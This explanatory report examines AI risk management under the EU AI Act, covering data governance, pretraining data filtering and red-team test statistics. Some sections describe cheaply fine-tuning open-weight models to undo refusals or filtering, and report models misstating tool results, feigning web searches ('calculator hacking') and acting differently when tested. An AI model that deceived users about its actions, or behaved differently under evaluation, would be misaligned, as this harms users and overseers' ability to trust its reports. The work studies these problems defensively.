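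The data also stop before delivery, a serious gap for anyone interested in AI systems in use. Menzies and colleagues mention workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM who put the cost of fixing a fault after delivery in large projects at 137 and 117 times the cost of fixing it early. Nobody can check those figures, because the participants did not provide the raw data.

None of this research covers trained models, where the cost of a late change probably depends on the fault. Lowering the limit on the order form from 25 to 20 milligrams takes a few minutes whenever it is done. If the company learns after release that its training records lacked kidney function, it may need new data, a new model, new tests and a new installation at every clinic. The first premise is plausible for faults like the missing kidney data, but a company that budgets for a hundredfold increase is relying on data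 from the 1970s.

The second premise is true only by comparison. Suppose the company adds a version for children that limits the dose per kilogram of body weight. If a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, typing 44 into the kilogram field, the software permits 2.2 times the intended maximum dose. The software works as designed, but it relies on the nurse to enter the weight correctly. Doctors who find the form too restrictive can also go back to paper. ISO asks designers in its draft to expect such behavior, and includes the "path of least resistance" among its examples of foreseeable misuse. A limit in the software still depends on users much less than a printed warning does, which is enough to justify the ranking.

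The third premise is most convincing for rare and serious harms. If the assistant would poison 1 patient in 10,000, a clinic with 1,000 patients a year would have its first case after ten years on average. A hundred such clinics would have ten poisonings a year between them, and each would probably look like an isolated mistake. A company that understands the drug can act before any of these cases occur, but only on hazards that somebody has thought of.

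The company may also never find out whether the measure was needed. It could count the daily doses that a filter blocked, but a form that cannot express daily doses leaves no such record. The company might then take years without a poisoning as proof that the hazard was small, an inference that ISO's draft warns against for machines.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they do not yet know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, which a British Royal Commission examined in the early 1900s, when its main worry was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

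According to Collingridge's dilemma, late changes do cost more, as the first premise states, but knowing this does not help. The study of 171 projects is somewhat reassuring about cost, since late changes to code need not be ruinous. But Collingridge was concerned more with how technology becomes entrenched in society than with programmers' hours. If a hospital has cut two pharmacist posts because the dosing assistant works so well, switching it off means recruiting two pharmacists, which software tools cannot speed up.

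The other half of the dilemma, not knowing the effects, is a bigger problem for some hazards than for others. Long before anyone automated the prescription, doctors knew that daily methotrexate could kill, so the company has no excuse for waiting to address that hazard. But it could hardly have predicted that pharmacists would become less careful after a year of good suggestions. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so a larger share of their effects is probably hard to foresee.

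Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply. For the dosing assistant, that could mean a dose table that the pharmacy can edit, an older version ready to reinstall, and a rule that the clinic keeps enough staff to work without the software. The company has to plan for most of this during design, so although the dilemma is a good argument against trying to settle everything before release, it also gives designers more to do early.

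### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model is never shown the harmful page it links to. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming mail.

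Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. Cullen's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, is closer to their position than the two titles suggest. It holds that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that finding the right level takes case-by-case judgement.

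The dosing assistant supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Whether "20 milligrams of methotrexate" is a safe output depends on how often the patient takes it and how well the patient's kidneys work. But the example also shows why their objection is weaker against safety by design than it seems. The order form, which is part of the system rather than the model, works because the company knew in advance that the assistant would be used for one drug, at one clinic, for adults with arthritis. Knowing the intended purpose gives the designer much of the information that the model lacks in the phishing case. The objection is much stronger against a developer who releases a general-purpose model and hopes that training alone will make it safe everywhere.

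The phishing example is also slightly dated. An AI agent that can open web pages could inspect the link before writing the email. But a careful fraudster would ask for the text first and add the link by hand, so the basic point still holds.

### Where the provider's duty stops

Article 9(3) covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. This limit is easy to apply to many hazards. For example, a model that suggests daily doses and an input field that accepts pounds as kilograms are both matters of design.

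A hospital may have no pharmacist on duty at night, and the software company cannot hire one. The company can write in the manual that nobody should use the software without a pharmacist. If that warning counts as reducing the risk, the risk falls within Article 9, and the company could then claim to have dealt with it by the measure that Guide 51 ranks last. If the warning does not count, the risk may fall outside the article. In either case, patients' safety at night depends on what the hospital does.

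The company could also make the software block every order until a pharmacist has logged in. This would address a staffing problem through design, but it would delay some urgent prescriptions. Providers can address many risks this way. How often they must do so depends on the meaning of "reasonably", which Article 9 does not define.

ISO's draft for machinery distinguishes more explicitly between the residual risk after the designer's measures and the residual risk after the user's, and it provides for information to flow in both directions. It also favours measures at the design stage, on the grounds that they are usually more effective than those the user adds. Article 9 concerns the first kind of residual risk. A provider can judge that risk acceptable by assuming that a pharmacist will be present, but the number of patients harmed will still depend on whether one is.

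### What governance documents emphasise

Lawmakers and standard-setters seem to write more about the later stages of an AI system's life. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other texts, most of them from the United States. Risks came up more in these texts at deployment and operation than at data collection. The Initiative takes this as a sign that current governance favours "downstream controls over early-stage intervention". It recommends more attention to the data stage, where developers can still check and filter what a model will learn.

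According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the Georgetown University centre that maintains AGORA, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the collection. Six documents are weak evidence that a thousand classifications are reliable, and a systematic validation study is still under way. According to a second-hand summary of the project's April 2026 report, which has the same title, the model has trouble distinguishing deployment from operation and tends to apply both labels too widely. If so, the error inflates the figures for those two stages, which ranked highest.

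A document can also mention a risk but say very little about it. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 US federal documents using a coding scheme that gives a text 1 point if it ignores a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, and 3 if it describes explicit measures. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored a 3. The set included proposals that never became law and mostly left out general laws that also apply to AI, which for a dosing assistant would include much of the law on medicines. They therefore treat the scores as a measure of attention, not of whether the rules are adequate.

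Even if the coding is accurate, a text can mention a risk that arises at one stage but can be addressed at another. For example, a rule that hospital software may not recommend a toxic dose describes a harm in operation, but a company could comply by changing the design of an order form.

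## Checking, correcting and filtering the data

Work on training data involves three jobs, each with its own methods. Developers check for errors and gaps, such as triage records with no oxygen level. They correct bias, such as when old welfare files make one group look more suspicious than it was. Makers of general-purpose models also filter out dangerous content, such as text about making viruses more infectious, so that the model never learns it. Doing one of these jobs well does little for the others, since a hiring archive with no typing errors can still consist of discriminatory decisions.

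### The checks in Article 10

Article 10 of the AI Act covers errors, gaps and bias, but does not mention dangerous knowledge. It applies to all the data that providers of high-risk systems use for training, testing and "validation", which here means tuning a model on records set aside for that purpose. If a system involves no training, the article covers only the test data. The list below follows the amended text in RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance* and applies it to the triage tool.

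| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, and the original purpose of personal data | Most records come from one university hospital | Patients who never reached any hospital |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Two clinicians rank the same patient 2 and 4 | A mistake both clinicians make |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | The "urgency" column holds nurses' decisions, not how ill patients were | Nothing, if someone asks the question honestly |
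| Quantity, suitability and gaps | Very few patients over ninety | Groups nobody thought of counting |
| Relevance | Children's records in a tool for adults | Records that a new treatment has made obsolete |
| Representativeness | 10% of patients need an interpreter, but only 2% of the records concern such patients | A group with plenty of records, all of them poor |
| Fit with the place of use | The buyers' oxygen sensors differ from those in the data | Changes the hospital makes later |
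| Examination for bias | Nurses ranked women with heart attacks lower than men | Groups the company cannot identify |

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. It gives no figures for these requirements. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the same standard to the labels.

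A data set can have a low overall error rate and still have many wrong labels for one group. Suppose 500 of 50,000 triage labels are wrong, and all 500 belong to the 1,000 patients who had heart attacks without chest pain. The data set as a whole is 99% correct, but half the labels for those patients are wrong. An auditor who rechecks 500 random records will find about five mistakes and may decide the labels are good enough. To find the problem, the auditor has to suspect in advance that this group's labels are unreliable and check them separately.

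The check on assumptions may matter most, even though it looks like paperwork. Cleaning the data does not help the company choose which labels to train its model on, for example. If it uses the urgency levels that nurses assigned, the model will learn to copy the nurses' judgments, including their failures to spot heart attacks. The company could instead use what happened later, such as admission to intensive care, but then a patient who was treated at once and recovered looks the same as one who was never in danger.

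Article 10 also singles out bias in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A welfare system that picks claims for investigation has this problem, because the city learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. If the system overlooks a certain kind of error, next year's training data will contain few examples of it.

Providers may combine several data sets to meet the requirements. For example, a company whose data includes too few very old patients could add records from a second hospital. But if nearly all the patients over ninety then come from that hospital, the model cannot easily separate the effects of age from the effects of the hospital's equipment and practices.

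### Using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, makes it hard to check for ethnic bias because it restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally much simpler.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect bias. The 2026 amendment replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the legal basis now covers finding and correcting bias in AI models and systems more widely. The conditions remain strict. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), document who has access,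 keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The GDPR still applies.

Synthetic data will often be insufficient by that test. Artificial patient records, for example, reproduce patterns in the data or assumptions used to make them, so they cannot show how nurses treated real patients from a group that nobody had recorded.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but other organisations that gained the new permission may decide not to use it.

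Even a company that uses it may not have enough cases. The hospital in the earlier examples sees 40,000 patients a year, 800 of them time-critical. If 5% of those 800 belong to a particular minority, that is 40 people. A tool that ranks 5% of critical patients too low would miss 2 of the 40 on average, and a tool that is twice as bad for this minority would miss 4. But the better tool would also miss 4 or more in about one year in seven, by chance. Records from ten hospitals would give a much clearer answer, but the rule against sharing the data may make them hard to pool.

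### Reweighting old records

Reweighting is a common way to correct a bias that a developer has found in the data. Suppose a city wants to train a model on 1,000 past welfare investigations. Group A accounts for 400 of them, and inspectors recorded errors in 200 of those. Group B accounts for the other 600, with 150 recorded errors. A model trained on these files will learn to treat membership of Group A, or anything correlated with it, such as a postcode, as a sign of error.

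Reweighting gives each record a weight that depends on its group and its label:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. Group A makes up 0.4 of the records, errors 0.35, and errors in Group A 0.2, so the weight for errors in Group A is 0.4 × 0.35 / 0.2 = 0.7.

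| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, error | 200 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Group A, no error | 200 | 1.3 | 260 |
| Group B, error | 150 | 1.4 | 210 |
| Group B, no error | 450 | 0.87 | 390 |

During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each wrong answer by the record's weight. The penalty for missing an error is then twice as large in Group B as in Group A. In the weighted data, errors make up 35% of each group (140 of 400 and 210 of 600), so group membership alone no longer predicts errors.

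Weighting does not change the labels. Suppose the inspectors counted late paperwork as an error in Group A but not in Group B, so that 60 of Group A's 200 "errors" were correct claims. The true number of errors in Group A is then 140, which matches the weighted total in the table. But only 98 of that total comes from real errors (140 × 0.7), and the other 42 comes from correct claims (60 × 0.7). The model can still learn to treat late paperwork as a warning sign in people who resemble Group A. Somebody would have to reread the files to remove that pattern.

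Reweighting can also erase a real difference. Group A's claimants may make more mistakes because their benefit has more complicated rules. If inspectors chose whom to investigate, the city cannot tell from the 1,000 files whether the difference is real. It could investigate a random sample of claims and compare the groups, but this would intrude on people it has no reason to suspect.

Combinations of groups cause another problem. Suppose the recorded errors break down like this:

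| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 140 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Group B | 35 of 300 | 115 of 300 |
| Both groups | 175 of 500 | 175 of 500 |

An analyst who compares women with men finds that errors make up 35% of the records for both and sees nothing to correct. After the city reweights by group, errors still make up 56% of the weighted records for women in Group A, against 19% for men in that group. The city could calculate separate weights for all four combinations of sex and group. But adding five age bands and ten nationalities would create 200 combinations with two labels each, or 400 cells for 1,000 files. With an average of 2.5 files per cell, many weights would reflect chance, and weighting cannot fill an empty cell. Amsterdam reweighted the data for its own welfare system but still needed a live pilot to find out whom the system would flag.

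### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Most developers deal with dangerous requests by training a finished model to refuse them, which leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. This is a particular weakness in open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model has learned) and train them further until the model stops refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it was never trained on dangerous text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data.

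Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps the roughly 92% of documents that contain few or none of them. A small language model examines the rest and removes those that are actually about the dangerous topics. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that training took. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, they used both stages, but only in the final phase of training.

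To measure the result, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but close to weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers observed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

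They then trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which a company might do innocently, soon disabled the safeguards they had tried adding after training, but it did not make the filtered models any more knowledgeable about the dangerous topics.

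A filtered model can still use the information removed from its training data if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is reasonable for a single paragraph, but weaker for a capable model that can combine many long documents.

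Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any kind of text.

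### How long the protection lasts

O'Brien and colleagues describe their 10,000 training steps as "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. The team expects the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the collection used for their test, including the questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard costs less than $100, provided that suitable data are available. On this estimate, the filter protects mainly for as long as the removed text is hard to collect.

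Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of words, leaving out viral proteins. The models came in five sizes, up to 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the more this filtering reduced its performance on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 even for the largest model. The loss was also uneven across viruses, with a single family accounting for about three-quarters of it in one test.

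An earlier study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), had given more hope that filtering would improve with scale. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing whole documents left the largest model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Removing only the medical words lowered that fraction to about 1/7,000, apparently because models learn a good deal from single sentences in otherwise harmless documents.

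These fractions measure how ignorant a model is after training, not how long it stays ignorant. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much further training a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough after document filtering, and 230,000 after word-level filtering. The figure rose to 2.1 million when training also included a short step, repeated throughout, that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. That is about twenty times as much as with document filtering alone, but still very little text.

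This result differs sharply from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer difficult questions. A model may relearn the vocabulary that helps it predict a field's articles long before it relearns the facts it needs to answer such questions.

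The findings also conflict on whether larger models are harder to restore. In one of their tests, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of the original training to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had reported. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Missing knowledge may also not explain all the resistance in the Deep Ignorance models, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that explanation on mathematical grounds.

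A more general doubt is that models can work out what developers withhold. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld training data for individual skills from models of chess, programming and other subjects. A chess model that had never explicitly trained on responding to check ranked the legal replies almost as well as one that had. When the researchers later supplied the missing data, models that had progressed further on everything else needed less of it. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. A delay may be worth having for an open-weight model that people will replace within a year, but a developer should not treat the capability as removed.

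### Why filtering did less for Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. It removed material on cyberattacks and kept material on general programming. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore added 57 percentage points, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain.

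Timing is one likely reason. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. K3.1 Pro, by contrast, is K3 with much more training on top, according to the announcement on the Kimi website. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the security material from two later stages, mid-training (which refines an existing model on selected data) and reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). This left in place anything K3 had already learned about hacking.

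The kind of ability probably matters more. Knowing a particular fact about a virus depends on having read it somewhere, but finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding programs, a skill Moonshot deliberately kept. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that the effect in such a case would be modest. The test also gives the model the program's source code and a short hint, so the model needs to remember less, as with the questions that O'Brien and colleagues asked alongside a passage containing the answer.

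The two percentages also make the effect look smaller than it was. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The model had three attempts at each task. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, which is surely too simple, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%:

$$1-(1-0.54)^3 \approx 0.90 \qquad 1-(1-0.43)^3 \approx 0.81$$

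To tell these explanations apart, Moonshot would have to train a comparable model from scratch on filtered data. Developers seldom disclose how much they filtered, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so few outsiders can make the comparison. Moonshot at least published a score with and without the cuts.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard allows a model to be very good at hacking as long as closed models are better. A risk assessor would still have to consider what people could do with a downloadable model that succeeds at four tasks in five.

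### What a filter takes away

Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody maintains. People doing these checks need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so the cuts probably make the models less useful to them too. The problem is even clearer with the dosing assistant, since a filter that removed all text about poisonous doses would also remove the explanation of why nobody should take methotrexate daily.

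Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering alone raised the error measure on biology questions about a third as much as it did on medical questions. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss in abilities outside biology, but this does not rule out similar damage to its models' knowledge of harmless biology.

The choice of what to remove can also threaten rights. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Simple keyword filters are well suited to removing mentions of a particular historical event, and removing them from public data affects every other model trained on those data. Under the necessity step of the proportionality test, a narrow filter against weapons knowledge is much easier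 to justify than one that removes a whole field, but outsiders can tell which kind a developer has used only if it publishes the criteria.

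## Testing before release, and how well it predicts behaviour in use

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. If a triage tool is specified to assign every patient with very low oxygen to level 1, a tester can enter a thousand such patients and count the exceptions. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in its intended conditions of use, for instance by comparing the tool's rankings with how ill several hundred emergency patients turned out to be. (Article 10 of the AI Act uses "validation" differently, for tuning a model.) A tool can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the company set the oxygen limit too low, so that the tool applies the limit correctly but leaves sick patients waiting.

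In stress testing, testers deliberately look for failures, for example by entering contradictory readings or a pulse of zero. Language models are usually stress-tested by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. Stress tests find failures efficiently, but they cannot show how often those failures will occur in use, because the testers picked the hard cases.

Testing in real conditions means running the system in a working emergency department. At first, it can rank real patients without showing nurses the results. This can reveal problems caused by faulty sensors or unusual patients, but not whether nurses would stop checking for themselves once they could see the ranking.

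### Setting the pass mark in advance

Article 9, in the European Commission's edition, requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider tests against "metrics and probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance, such as the earlier limit of 2% on the share of time-critical patients the triage tool places below level 2.

The threshold has to be probabilistic because a test covers only a sample of patients. Suppose the company tests the tool on 100 critical patients and it ranks one too low. The measured error rate of 1% looks like a pass, but a tool with a true error rate of 4% would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

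A stricter company could demand 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. With 149 critical patients, the tool would have to make no mistakes to pass, and a good tool with a true rate of 1% would fail more than three times in four. With 1,000 critical patients, the company could allow 12 mistakes, and the same good tool would pass about four times in five. A larger test protects the company as well as the patients, but 1,000 critical patients is more than the example hospital sees in a year.

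Article 9(8) does not specify a confidence level or a number of cases, so a provider can still choose a low standard at the start.

### How much a test without failures can prove

Companies often report that a test produced no failures. Medicine has a simple formula for interpreting such results, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some of those surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

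If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works for more than about 30 tests.

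If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use it 100,000 times a day, it could still fail up to 100 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the company would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 10 a day, and 300,000 to lower it to 1.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

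Kaur still sees some value in such tests. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 520 prompts without a failure only about once in 200 attempts, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. If a regulator is unsure whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Public test sets are therefore reasonably good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes people worry about.

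### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes independent tests, but test writers often produce many variations on one idea. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family are mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), a standard correction that Kaur describes treats them as equivalent to about 880 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from 100 failures a day to about 340. Kaur calls this a rough approximation.

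Language models also give different answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that when fixed prompts were run repeatedly, about 5.5% of answers were failures even at the setting that minimises randomness. A prompt with that failure rate would have a 94.5% chance of passing a single run, but about a 94% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. Running each prompt once can still give a fair average over many prompts, but it is a poor way to decide that any one of them is safe.

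When testers run each prompt several times, they should say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic about Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported four for which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced one bad response, the rate per response was 0.24%, and if all five responses were bad each time, it was 1.2%. The rate per response is the relevant one for users, but the disclosure did not give enough detail to calculate it.

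A test can also show no failures because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical evidence, advises readers of a study that reports no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the person or program grading an AI test notices only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

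The most demanding assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Even if the triage tool passes a million tests on adults, it could fail at any rate with children. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The prompts could still be useful stress tests if they resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

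Skilled red-teamers can get around some of these limits. If their methods succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign against a new model raises the odds that it is acceptable ninefold. If the methods succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failed campaign raises those odds only 1.5 times. Kaur therefore asks laboratories to try their methods on a model they know to be unsafe and report how often the attack works. A campaign of a hundred connected prompts counts as one trial, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

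### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. **Sample.** Take a random set of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a certain user message and delete the rest.
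2. **Generate.** Have the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Use an automated process to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

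One study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

A developer may first want to know whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases that both methods covered and in which the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

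The simulation also forecasts actual rates. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecaster who knew only which misbehaviours were common would also achieve a high correlation, because some occurred about once in 100,000 replies and others about 300 times.

A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with the rates already measured for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only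 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know beforehand which rates are about to change.

These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
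| Stating as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation succeeded in the first row, where it predicted that lying about tools would triple. In the last three rows, it predicted a fall but the rate rose. For calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had searched for the answer, the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

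To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulator. The simulator accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the most likely fault, but only a forecast for a later model can show whether that was enough.

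The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. The team's first forecasts for GPT-5.4, filed before release in March 2026, were not significantly better than either comparison (p = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts). After release, the team improved the simulator and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real outcomes. The results above come from the April forecasts, though the comparison data were corrected later. The other 40 of the 60 pairs come from models whose outcomes were already available.

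The audit in the third step has had one success, with calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, however, has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping stress tests for these cases.

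The fifth step can also fail to detect a wrong forecast, because the same graders work before and after release. If they miss a lie in the simulation, they will miss it in real use too. The forecast would then look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates of lying were both too low.

The method is harder to apply to agents, which are models that can edit files or send messages. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, another model could tell its imitations from real responses only about half the time, no better than guessing.

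Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's recent data. But a company selling its first triage tool has no earlier conversations to replay. It could run the tool on old patient records, but these would not show how nurses respond to the tool's rankings.

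### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability undermines the assumption that tests resemble use, even when the questions are realistic.

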